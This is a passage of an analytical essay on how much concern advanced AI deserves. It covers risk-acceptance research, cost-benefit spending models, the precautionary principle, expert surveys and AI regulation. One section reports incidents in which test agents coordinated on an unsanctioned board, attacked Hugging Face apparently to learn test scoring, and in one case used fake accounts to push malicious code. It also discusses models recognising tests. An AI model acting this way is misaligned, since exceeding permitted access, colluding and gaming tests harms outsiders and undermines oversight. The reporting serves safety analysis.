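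## How can one judge the right level of concern about a technology?

Bostrom told UnHerd that he wanted concern about AI to reach its optimal level and stop there, but he gave no method for finding that level. Since the 1960s, engineers, psychologists, economists and lawyers have studied the similar problem of how much risk from a technology people should accept and how much they should give up to reduce it. They often had nuclear power in mind. Most of them were thinking of dangers far smaller than human extinction, which limits how well their methods fit advanced AI.

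### Risks that people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed using accident statistics to judge how much risk from a technology is acceptable. He argued that society finds an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial, error and correction, so if people have long tolerated one technology, they should also accept a new one that is just as useful and kills fewer people. After comparing deaths per hour of exposure across many activities, Starr concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, as from things others impose on them.

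He applied the yardstick to power stations. By his count, a one-gigawatt conventional station caused about four deaths a year, and he took that as the standard for a nuclear one. A nuclear station that killed nobody in most years but had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that killed 4,000 people would also average four deaths a year, so it would just meet the standard. Many people would still prefer the conventional station.

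The yardstick's main weakness is that it treats what people have put up with as what they would choose. Generations of city dwellers breathed coal smoke without knowing how many of them it killed, and most could not have stopped it. The yardstick also depends on a history of accidents that people survived and learned from, and nobody could learn from a launch of advanced AI that killed everyone.

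### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, replaced accident records with a questionnaire. They asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The procedure had four steps:

1. Some participants rated risks and others rated benefits. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial.
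2. Everyone then judged whether each present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change.
3. The researchers divided the perceived risk by that factor to get an acceptable level of risk.
4. Participants rated each item on nine scales, such as whether the risk was new or old, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans. Motor vehicles scored 50 for risk, and participants wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level of risk was about 6.3.

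Both studies found that two qualities explain much of how risky something seems. Slovic and his colleagues called them dread and the unknown. People dread a risk that could kill many at once, is usually fatal and inspires gut-level fear. A risk counts as unknown if it is new, if its effects are delayed, or if neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well. Some of the 2013 answers show how much dread matters:

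| Item | Perceived risk | Kills many at once (1–7) | Dread (1–7) | Times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Skiing | 29 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| X-rays | 20 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Participants who rated 30 risks judged nuclear power to be riskier than cars, although cars kill far more people. They rated X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, among the smallest risks. The order of the risks had hardly changed since 1978, although many of the risks themselves had.

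Advanced AI was not on the list, but it would probably score high on both qualities, since it is new, hard to understand and possibly catastrophic. People would therefore tend to fear it whether the danger were small or large, so strong public fear is weak evidence of how large the danger is. The fear can still be reasonable, because someone can care about whether people chose a risk, or whether an accident could destroy a whole community, without misjudging the number of deaths.

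The answers about acceptable risk are less useful. On average, the participants wanted skiing to be twelve times safer but were content with the risk from handguns, which they had rated the greatest. The average can also hide disagreement. If half the participants want handguns to be ten times safer and the other half would accept ten times the risk, the kind of average used here is 1, or "acceptable". In 1978 people wanted larger reductions in the risks they thought were greater, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant link of that kind. The method measures how people feel about a danger, so someone still has to find out separately how large the danger is.

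### How fear grows or fades

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why experts and the public often disagree about risks. They compared society to a series of amplifiers. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends each pass on part of what they hear about a danger and add their own interpretation. Concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy or dramatic, when experts argue in public, and when the subject brings to mind a frightening image such as a mushroom cloud. People then act on their concern, and the results lead to more coverage.

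The main example is the accident at Three Mile Island, which probably killed nobody but led to stricter rules and more opposition to reactors around the world. Operators also shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, which may have added to the danger because shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of operation.

Alarm can also spread to safe products. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers at first welcomed their rivals' trouble. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who had made it.

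The same process can make people worry too little. Kasperson and colleagues listed serious dangers that attracted little public interest, including smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. *Risk Within Reason* similarly argues that society often gives too much weight to the uncertain risks of frontier technologies and does too little about the risks from cars and diet.

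Concern may be easier to raise than to lower. The physicist Alvin Weinberg said it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested how fear spreads by giving people balanced information and having them pass it along a chain. The messages became more negative as they travelled, especially on dreaded subjects, and showing people the original information again did little to correct this. The experiment used short chains, so it can't show how a whole country would react over several years, but it supports Bostrom's fear that concern might rise past the right level.

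A strong reaction to a small accident can be reasonable. Engineers may learn from a minor fault in a new kind of reactor that nobody understands the system, but learn little from a train crash that kills dozens of people. Kasperson and colleagues went further and rejected the distinction between a "true" risk and a socially "distorted" one, because public reactions help determine how much harm an event does. But without a separate estimate of the danger, nobody can tell whether a reaction was too strong. Kasperson and colleagues also described their framework as an early one that could not yet predict which risks would cause alarm.

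### How much is a smaller risk worth?

Economists try to measure a danger and the cost of reducing it in the same units. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to take a job that will kill one of them. Together they want $10 million to accept one expected death. American government agencies use values of about that size when they set safety rules.

If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the average American produces in a year, about $85,000. It's a single payment to protect perhaps 40 years of remaining life, though, and spread over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from this calculation and then allows for the fact that spending might not work very well. In his model, the best budget satisfies

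amount spent ÷ amount consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on reducing it rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure for it. He sets the risk at 1 per cent and the value of a life at 180 times yearly consumption. Multiplying the three (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of their consumption on reducing the risk.

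Jones's full model gives much larger budgets. In the main case, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's national output would remove half of that removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people already alive. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the average budget was 8.1 per cent of output, but the best budget was zero in a third of the runs.

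How much people should do about a danger depends on how much they can reduce it as well as on how large it is. Spending nothing can therefore be right even when the risk is substantial, if money would hardly reduce it. If the extinction risk in the main case were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if the risk stayed at 1 per cent but spending were only a fifth as effective.

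According to Gilson (2026), Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its output, or more than $310 billion a year, on making advanced AI safer. Jones's model assumes that companies will build the technology anyway and is used only to estimate how much to spend on safety, so it can justify a very large research budget without justifying any hostility to the technology.

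Cost-benefit analysis is much less decisive when economists use it to decide whether to build advanced AI at all. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, yet they conclude that society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. If nearly all the danger comes 50 years later, the limit rises to 1.2 per cent. Jones's earlier paper, "The A.I. Dilemma", could justify a total risk of 33 per cent under one assumption about the value of extra wealth, and Bostrom's simplest model gives 97 per cent. The models differ in their assumptions about what AI would bring, how much people value money and how heavily the future counts. A government can use them to find out which of these assumptions matters most, but not to get a single acceptable level of risk.

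Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Large budgets for this purpose therefore don't have to rest on the interests of people who may never be born, as some critics suspect they do. Shulman and Thornley also argue that basing policy on the interests of all future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government can't impose.

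### Taking precautions against precautions

The precautionary principle, which the Philippine judges used against Golden Rice, is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Governments adopted a mild version in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, which says that uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection. A group of environmentalists, scientists and officials who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 wanted a strict version, which places the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a risky activity.

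In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the mild version of the principle, since people sensibly buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. He objects to the strict version, which requires regulation whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both carry risks and the strict version forbids both.

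One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. A proposal to reduce the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives a year or over 100. Precaution seems to require the lower limit but also counts against it, because large expenses can harm people's health too, for example by leaving them with less money for other needs. With cost-benefit analysis, officials at least know what they need to find out. If they value a life at $10 million, the new limit is worthwhile when it saves 20 or more people a year.

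A strict precautionary rule for AI would forbid launching it without proof that it was safe. Applied consistently, the rule would also forbid banning AI without proof that nobody would die of a disease it could have cured. Sunstein thinks people overlook this second requirement partly because losses bother them more than missed gains do. Dangers that are easy to picture also get more attention, and people often think about how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. The harm from a permanent block would be particularly easy to overlook, because nobody would ever meet a patient whom advanced AI had saved.

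Defenders of precaution can answer that extinction is different because nobody can recover from it. Sunstein partly agrees, and in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he keeps a narrow principle against catastrophe for the very worst risks. This principle is harder to apply to AI, because Bostrom would count a permanent block as a catastrophe too. A temporary pause avoids both outcomes while it lasts, so the principle favours a pause, provided that people can end it.

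### Would less concern be better?

People often prefer whatever they already have. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers several combinations of price and reliability. Some customers had a very reliable supply and others a poor one, but about 60 per cent of each group chose to keep what they had. Only about 6 per cent of each group chose what the other group had.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Under the test, people who think that increasing something would be bad also consider whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present level is the best one. Most possible levels are not the best, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. The paper's main example was human intelligence. Many people object to raising it with a safe medical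 treatment, but hardly any of them would want to lower it.

The test also applies to concern about AI. Someone who thinks more concern would be harmful should say whether less would be better, and if not, why today's level is right. The test also gives some reason to question Bostrom's own judgment. In 2023 he said the best level of concern was slightly above the existing one, although public concern had risen sharply that year. If he would have said "slightly more" a year earlier too, the existing level was probably influencing his answer.

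A preference for the present level can pass the test in two ways. The disruption of changing may outweigh the benefits, which is one reason the United States keeps its old units of measurement. Or the possible losses may be much greater than the possible gains, which is a natural defence for people who oppose launching superintelligence soon. Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and superintelligence would be one.

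A second version of the test accounts for the cost of changing. Imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Almost nobody would put the poison back. So people who objected to higher intelligence in the first place were probably wrong that its results would be bad. Both versions can expose a bias, but neither shows how much intelligence, or how much concern, is best.

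### One step more

Economists would read "optimal level of concern" as a statement about small changes. Concern is too low as long as a little more of it would prevent more expected harm than it causes. It is too high if a little less would do more good than harm. For AI, a small increase is worthwhile when

fall in catastrophe probability × badness of a catastrophe > rise in the probability of a permanent block × badness of a block + other harm

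Suppose, purely for illustration, that more concern would reduce the probability of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9 per cent and raise the probability of a permanent block from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If nothing else changes, the extra concern is worthwhile unless a block is more than twice as bad as a catastrophe, because it reduces the probability of catastrophe by twice as much as it raises the probability of a block.

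A block could hardly be worse than extinction if life without advanced AI is better than death. On the impersonal view, even Bostrom would rate a block as about as bad as extinction, not worse. On the person-affecting view, the average person in his simplest model loses 1,360 years of life to a block and 1,400 to a catastrophe. Given these estimates, the extra concern is worthwhile on either view.

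The next increase in concern may not be worthwhile. Suppose the chance of catastrophe has fallen to 5 per cent and the chance of a permanent block on advanced AI has risen to 5 per cent. If still more concern would lower the first to 4.8 per cent and raise the second to 6 per cent, it is worthwhile only if a block is less than a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. Even if they agreed on all the probabilities, someone who thinks humanity could achieve nine-tenths of its potential without advanced AI would want more concern, while Bostrom would want to stop at the current level.

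Delay belongs under "other harm", and it can change the result of the first example. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, when the probability of catastrophe is about 10 per cent, a year's delay does about as much harm as raising that probability by 2.25 percentage points. The extra concern in the first example has a net benefit of only about half a point, so it would stop being worthwhile if it delayed the launch by more than about three months. On the impersonal view, a delay of that length hardly matters.

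### Concern has no dial

The rule assumes that someone can raise concern a little and then stop. In practice, a campaign may have almost no effect, or it may start the kind of stampede that Bostrom fears. Suppose the campaign in the first example has a 90 per cent chance of working as planned and a 10 per cent chance of setting off a panic, which reduces the probability of catastrophe to 7 per cent but raises the probability of a block to 20 per cent. On average, the campaign makes catastrophe 1.2 percentage points less likely and a block 2.35 percentage points more likely. It is now worthwhile only if a block is less than about half as bad as a catastrophe, even though a panic is unlikely.

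This is a reason for caution about campaigns that are hard to reverse. It is a much weaker objection to safety research or to tests that a company can pass, since neither depends on making people afraid. Too little concern can also spread from person to person. After several years without an accident, people may relax because those around them have, even if the danger is growing.

The number of people who hold a view is weak evidence that it is right. If a thousand people are worried because they all read the same article, their worry is only one piece of evidence. Sunstein describes how people treat other people's decisions as information, so that an idea gains support partly because it already has some. He suspects that the precautionary principle spread through international agreements in this way.

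Concern also comes in different kinds, so a single level can't describe it. A person may worry about jobs, electricity bills, surveillance or extinction, and worrying more about one may do nothing to address the others. Bostrom told UnHerd that people were having "completely unnecessary feuds" over which concerns to take seriously, when all of them needed attention. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to ask what a particular group would do if it worried more. Engineers might run more tests, while voters might demand a ban on data centres that would do little for safety.

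People's objections also deserve some weight even when they have misjudged the danger. A town can refuse a factory because it doesn't trust the owner, or because other people would get all the profits. Kasperson and colleagues point out that standard risk estimates leave out fairness and whether people can hold anyone responsible. Haggstrom's demand for consent to superintelligence is a similar objection, and calculating the best level of concern would not answer it.

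Knowing the best level of concern doesn't entitle anyone to mislead people to bring it about. Concern is partly a belief about how likely a harm is, and that belief should follow the evidence, whether or not it is useful. An official who plays down a danger to prevent panic may also cause a worse panic later. Britain's mistaken assurances that beef was safe, for example, helped cause the panic over genetically modified crops.

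## Is concern about AI now too low, too high or misdirected?

How much concern AI deserves depends partly on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and people who study that question disagree widely. The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, which in autumn 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Gizmodo reported the median answer under the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. But depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

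| Who answered | Date | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Future AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same outcome, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
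| 59 people attending a summit on existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so the estimated risk from loss of control should be no higher than the estimated risk from AI overall. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that naming a cause makes a disaster seem more likely.

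Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on short-term questions about politics and economics. In the tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they debated AI with the experts for months, and neither side changed its views much. The institute also asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause extinction. Their median answer was a few per cent when they were asked for a percentage, but below one in a million when they were asked for odds and given examples of rare events. Many people apparently write "2 per cent" when they mean "very unlikely".

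The 25 per cent figure comes from people who had mostly chosen to work on these risks, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. They also disagreed about what they were estimating. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad".

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 answers her team coded, 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, the most common concern, while 4 per cent mentioned controlling AI or aligning it with human values and 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. She concludes that headlines about extinction misrepresent the field. Her results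 are compatible with those of AI Impacts, however, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry most about fake videos, which already exist.

Differences of this size matter for policy. In Jones's main spending model, a risk of 1 per cent justified a huge safety budget and a risk of 0.1 per cent justified none. Surveys can't settle which figure is closer to the truth, and most of these estimates were made before the events of 2026.

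### A low risk that depends on weak models

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the danger from its own models. In August 2026 it raised its rating for harm from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", as explained in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that rating for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

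A rating of this kind becomes outdated as models improve, so although it is reassuring about July 2026, it provides very little evidence about 2028. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the reasons, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and his colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR later got much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders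 can't fully check that judgment because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Both reviews concern one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is based on an earlier, broader pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. That pilot ended months before the summer's most serious incident.

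### Agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted several days. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the test was scored.

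Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

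Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. If they had recognised the test, their good behaviour would be poor evidence of how they behave when they aren't being tested.

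Anthropic also found four cases in which its models gained access to outside systems during tests run by one partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe.

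Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, while 9 in 43 is about one in five. The rates differ so much because most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no opportunity to attack anything real. Neither rate can be used to predict how often a model in ordinary use would misbehave. Even for an exact repeat of the British test, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 per cent, because the estimate is based on only 43 runs.

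The incidents show that current agents will sometimes harm outsiders while pursuing a task, that they can coordinate without permission, and that experienced testers can fail to contain them. They aren't evidence that any model wanted power or meant to harm humanity. In the four misconfigured tests, the models had reason to think their targets weren't real. But a much more capable system could do great damage for an equally mundane reason, such as trying to get a better test score.

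*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic had told Congress such incidents were the result of misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked back the statement. Misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there.

### Safety work and law that lag behind

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that people are doing far too little. He expects AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years, with goals that may differ from ours and abilities that we can't effectively constrain. He says competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging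 Face attack.

Someone can hold this view and still think well of today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. People can still check most of what today's systems produce, but this will be much harder when the systems understand the work better than the people checking it.

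Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is hard to say confidently how large the risk could be even a few months ahead. Laws take longer than that to pass, and Congress has not yet passed any of the main bills to regulate advanced AI.

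Companies can also loosen their own rules. Nathan Calvin, the critic Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

Benton and Cotra both have ties to METR, an organisation that becomes more important if others share their worry, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting them. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, and they are getting stronger faster than people are learning to control them, too little safety work is being done, even for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent.

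It is a much weaker argument for frightening the public. Nearly three-quarters of Americans already say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence, so that scientists can develop common standards and governments can enforce them. When the organisers of the 2026 summit asked attendees which fields most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, while advocacy and governance came near the top.

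### Is the talk of extinction unfounded?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against alarm about AI. They say an AI's abilities do not automatically give it power, because people decide which systems it can use and what it may do without approval. They also argue that organisations take decades to rebuild their work around a new technology, which leaves time to notice and correct mistakes. They think nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extinction, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Drastic controls based on such guesses, they warn, could concentrate AI in a few hands and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves.

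The surveys support them on probabilities, because an estimate that falls from a few per cent to less than one in a million when the question changes is unreliable. But that doesn't show the risk is low, and a government that can't rule out a 5 per cent risk still has to decide what to do about it. The Hugging Face attack weakens their point about power, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. It doesn't refute the point, since people noticed the attack, investigated it and could change the tests.

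Others complain mainly about the harm that alarm does. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was held back. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said on the podcast No Priors in January 2026 that doomsday talk was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. His company sells most of the chips such investments would buy, but he could still be right.

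The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, published in late 2023, compared AI with nuclear power and genetic engineering. It called the risks of superintelligence "purely theoretical and fictional", and blamed exaggerated fears of biotechnology for worsening malnutrition and "killing millions". The comparison with nuclear power has some merit, because air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented has killed many people. The claim about biotechnology is overstated, since even the Golden Rice estimate, which was probably too high, was 1.4 million years of life lost, not millions of deaths.

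To show that talk of extinction is already causing deaths, critics would need to name something useful it has stopped. Restrictions on driverless cars are the best-documented case of AI rules that may cause injuries, but regulators imposed them after accidents. Opponents of data centres mostly talk about bills, water and noise. Bostrom's models show that delaying advanced AI could do enormous harm, but so far that harm, like extinction, is a forecast.

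### Did Bostrom retreat?

The Daily Beast cited Bostrom in support of this side, saying he had done "an about-face". Jordan Chase-Young, who posted a transcript of part of the UnHerd interview, wrote that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", apparently a joke about a label the investor Peter Thiel had used.

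These readings had some basis. When the interviewer asked whether he regretted the focus on risk, Bostrom answered "Yeah". He explained that the risks had been neglected for decades, with perhaps 10,000 people building AI and about five thinking about how to control it, and that there was now less need to add to the concern. But he hadn't changed sides. He also said that the best level of concern was still slightly above the existing one, which even The Daily Beast mentioned, though he worried that people could become far too concerned.

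The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, made this point in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023). He noted that roughly the first four-fifths of the interview dealt with the dangers of AI. He couldn't see why Bostrom should regret having raised concern when Bostrom himself said it had been too low all along.

Mowshowitz also argued that most people who feared AI already accepted Bostrom's main claims. He quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the institute that proposed the treaty banning superintelligence. Bensinger had written in 2022 that MIRI's leaders would regard never building advanced AI as "the worst catastrophe in history", but he thought society was much more likely to do too little than too much.

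Bostrom gave no probability for a permanent block, but Mowshowitz put it between 1 and 10 per cent, assuming that advanced AI is not too hard to build and that civilisation survives for at least a few decades. He disagreed with Bostrom partly because he thought AI much harder to stop, and partly because he doubted that a society could lock itself into one attitude for ever.

Mowshowitz also thought a permanent block would be far less bad than extinction. If he had to choose between never building advanced AI and launching it, he would accept some chance that the launch killed everyone, more than 2 per cent but far less than 50. If he were indifferent at 20 per cent, launching would keep 80 per cent of the future's value on average. A world without advanced AI would then also be worth 80 per cent, making a permanent block a fifth as bad as extinction. On Bensinger's account, a block loses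 nearly everything. Both favoured more concern, Bensinger because of the probabilities and Mowshowitz partly because he thought a block would do less damage.

Mowshowitz added that the optimal level of concern depends on the quality of the response. A society that chooses well-aimed precautions needs less fear to get the same protection, and does less damage, than one that can only swing what Bostrom called a "big wrecking ball". Mowshowitz expected ordinary political pressure to produce the wrong concerns, and therefore the wrong precautions.

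### Water, electricity and extinction

Three years later, that prediction looks fairly accurate. American cities and counties have adopted hundreds of moratoria on data centres, while Congress has set no binding safety standard for the most capable models. Pausing data centre construction over concerns about water supplies doesn't make a model easier to control, and a developer can train the same model somewhere else.

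Some of the anger is also poorly matched to the harm. In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025), the writer Andy Masley calculated that all American data centres, most of which were not running AI, used about 0.2 per cent of the country's fresh water in 2023. Electricity is a more serious complaint. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and might use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. Even when their share of national use is small, data centres can strain a town's wells or raise a region's utility bills.

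AI researchers rarely put these problems first. In the University College London survey, 1.4 per cent named energy and resources, 1.3 per cent the environment and 1.1 per cent "slop", or low-quality content made by AI. Karanam found that nearly a quarter instead mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However, the researchers' ranking is a poor guide to what people living near proposed data centres should put up with, since the researchers may not be among them.

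Critics on the other side think concern about extinction is the distraction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their argument that speculation about the future draws discussion, research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna go further and treat predictions of doom and promises of paradise as two versions of the same hype. They have a strong point about evidence. People wrongly refused a job or a benefit by a faulty system can be identified and compensated, and rules that protect them don't depend on forecasts.

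In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about catastrophic risks from AI makes people worry less about its immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

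So people can hold both worries. Legislators are less able to address both, because their time is limited and each bill needs votes. The experiments did not test the effect of these limits. Even specialists in existential risk disagree about priorities. At the 2026 summit, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while on average respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on AI that takes over by itself. One critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited like-minded people and given them essays promoting work to prevent people from seizing power with AI.

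### What warnings lead to

Bostrom feared that warnings about AI would merge into general hostility. Mowshowitz thought a warning could raise one kind of concern without raising the others much. Neither had data, but Mowshowitz offered Bostrom's career as an example. He argued that without Bostrom, far fewer people would worry about extinction, but nearly as many would dislike AI for other reasons.

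Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023, when prominent researchers began warning publicly about extinction. But ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and schools, artists and office workers soon had their own reasons to worry. National polls can't show which of these explains the increase.

Local opponents of data centres mostly cite ordinary problems for their towns, which counts somewhat against Bostrom's fear. If talk of extinction were driving their campaigns, they should mention it often. But people don't always give their real motives, and AI's frightening reputation may make them less willing to tolerate a noisy data centre.

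Warnings have also produced some narrow rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not restrict chatbots or block data centres. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version when regulating AI was politically unpopular. The history of SB 53 suggests that alarm can lead to targeted rules when specialists have a specific proposal ready and the affected companies can accept it.

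A better test would be to show randomly chosen people a warning about extinction, with or without a concrete remedy such as independent testing, and then ask whether they support various policies. If Bostrom is right, the warning should increase support for banning data centres and chatbots as well as for testing the most capable models, whereas if Mowshowitz is right, it should mainly increase support for testing. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest to this, but they measured people's worries, not their support for bans.

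## Does the danger from synthetic biology argue for developing AI first?

Bostrom worries that humanity could block advanced AI and then die of something else, and he gave UnHerd the example of synthetic biology. He wanted advanced AI to arrive before any revolution in biotechnology. If he is right, even a temporary halt to AI is dangerous if it lasts long, because people would have to survive whatever biologists invent in the meantime. That could be a reason to build AI sooner, but its strength depends on how large the biological danger is and how much of it advanced AI would remove.

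### Which danger do forecasters think is larger?

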